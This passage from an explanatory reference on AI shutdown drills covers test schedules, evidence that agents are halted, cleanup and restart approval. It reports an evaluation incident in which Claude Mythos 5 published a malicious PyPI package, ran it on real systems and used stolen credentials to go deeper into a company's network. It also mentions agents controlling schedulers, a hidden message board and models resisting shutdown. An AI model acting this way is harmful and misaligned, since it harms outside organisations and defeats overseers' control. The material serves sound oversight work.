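| Ostrey tests the script | Average chance of a hidden fault | Chance just before the next test |
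|---|---|---|
| Every year | 21% | 39% |
| Every three months | 6% | 12% |
| Every month | 2% | 4% |
| Every week | 0.5% | 1% |

Ostrey allowed the agent program layer a failure probability of 0.2. With yearly tests, hidden faults alone would push the probability above that limit, but with monthly tests they would contribute a tenth of it. The calculation assumes that every test finds the fault and that somebody repairs it the same day.

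It also assumes that faults occur evenly through the year, when many come with upgrades. Ostrey should run extra tests after any change to the login system, the scheduler, the network or the on-call list. After a large change, it should also restart its count of successful tests. If it tests nightly and replaces the scheduler after eight months, the first 240 successes were tests of the old system.

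Anthropic's incidents involved a hidden fault in containment rather than in a stop layer. A misconfiguration had left test machines connected to the internet. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environment, knew about the connection until late July. Anthropic says checking every internet path before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal it sooner.

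Some checks are easy enough to run between tests. A program can log in with the emergency account every day, and someone can ring the callback number once a month. Tests can also create faults, for instance if an engineer disconnects the power relays for a drill and forgets to reconnect them. The last step of each test should therefore be to check that every layer is ready again.

### Evidence that the halted system cannot supply

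After a halt, the quickest way to check for surviving agents is to ask the scheduler. This is also the weakest evidence, because the scheduler may have lost contact with some machines, and the agents may control it. Confirmation should come from sources that the agents can't write to:

| Evidence | Source | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Meters on the rack circuits, after the UPS | An agent program on a server that is still switched on |
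| Network counters | Switches that the agents cannot log in to | Computing that sends nothing |
| Job list from a separate path | Each machine, through the emergency account | Machines that are not on Ostrey's list |
| Physical inspection | A technician at the racks | Machines in other rooms or at other companies |

A power reading of zero at the right circuit is nearly conclusive evidence that the machines are off, provided the rack has no battery. A low reading is harder to interpret. Suppose a machine draws six kilowatts while its copy of the model answers requests and two kilowatts when idle. A forgotten copy that was busy would show up on the meter, but a forgotten scaffold might add only a few watts. Power use can also fall by tens of megawatts while the machines stay on, as it did during Facebook's 2021 outage.

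Network counters record how many packets have passed through each port of a switch. After a halt, they should rise only with the routine maintenance traffic that Ostrey has measured beforehand. These counters and the bank's own record of the last payment are useful because no agent can edit them.

To make the separate job list, an engineer logs in to each machine and looks at its processes directly. She may find agents that the scheduler shows as "Terminating" or no longer shows. If a machine doesn't respond, she should count its agents as running until a technician has checked it.

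All these checks start from a list of machines, so they can all miss any machine that isn't on it. Ostrey can compare its list with the data center companies' invoices, which are an independent record of every rack it rents. A list of machines isn't enough to confirm that nobody is using a particular model, as OpenAI learned when it found another checkpoint in use six days after the reported shutdown.

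### What the agents leave behind

Agents can leave things behind that keep causing harm after every instance has stopped. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, believing the registry was part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it took there to get further into the company's infrastructure.

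PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. On July 23 Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Stopping them prevented further incidents of this kind, but it couldn't delete code from other people's machines or invalidate stolen credentials. Only the owners could do that. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing before it notified them on July 27. On July 30 it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone told the owners of the other 14 systems that had run the package.

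The search for anything left over after a halt has to be thorough. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organization's systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 percent chance of missing all six.

At Ostrey, the search would cover queued payments, scheduled jobs, rented cloud machines, messages already sent, and any keys or accounts the agents had created. Records from the bank, mail server and cloud provider are better places to look than the agents' own logs. The first task is to remove anything that could restart an agent, because the halt may not last while it remains. Less urgent problems, such as a wrong customs form, can wait until the morning.

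### Who should witness the tests

Ostrey benefits from good results, so somebody else should watch the tests and check the readings. California is considering such a rule for the largest AI developers. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that asked experts to study several proposals, including a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organization would verify "on an ongoing basis", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The order didn't require a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out.

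The recommendations followed in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them as requiring companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (Al Bayan) reports that independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically, partly to ensure that advanced models can't resist a shutdown or copy their components to other servers. Such tests would go beyond Ostrey's ordinary drills, which assume that agents don't resist. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

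A witness the company chooses and pays may go easy on it. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR says auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel recommends that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. For Ostrey, the insurer is a natural witness because it loses money if a halt fails, although it would probably need to hire an engineer.

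The witness should choose the date of the unannounced drill, take readings directly from the meters and see the result of every test. If Ostrey ran 310 tests and reported only the 300 that succeeded, the 3/n rule would suggest a failure rate below 1 percent, although about 3 percent of the tests had failed.

Outside reviews of real incidents are also useful if they cover the halt. METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident did not cover it. In July, Anthropic was discussing a METR review of Anthropic's own incidents, in which METR would have access to all the transcripts.

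Research for this reference found no published account of an AI developer holding a full-scale shutdown drill. The search was not systematic, so such an account may exist, and companies may also hold drills that they never publish. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave of their incidents concern real stops rather than drills. Anthropic's account gives the date it stopped its evaluations but not how long the stop took.

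### Who may approve a restart

People who decide whether to restart a system are often under more pressure than people who order a halt, because customers are waiting and the danger seems to have passed. When OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the agents' message board, which other staff had already seen.

Ostrey's rule that two named managers must clear the stop flag should therefore come with conditions. One of the two should come from outside the team that runs the agents. Before the managers decide, the engineers who handled the incident should tell them in writing what caused it, what has changed since, which leftovers remain and whether every stop layer works again. Any of those engineers should be able to block the restart by objecting, until someone has answered the objection. If nobody knows the cause, the managers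 can still approve a small trial, perhaps ten agents with a payment limit of $100 a minute and an engineer watching.

When a government orders the halt, the company can't decide alone whether to restart the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under the proposals, the state would lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and its Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order. A court could also temporarily suspend an order at the developer's request. The model could therefore be running again before investigators found out what went wrong, unless the state treated an unexplained cause as a continuing danger.
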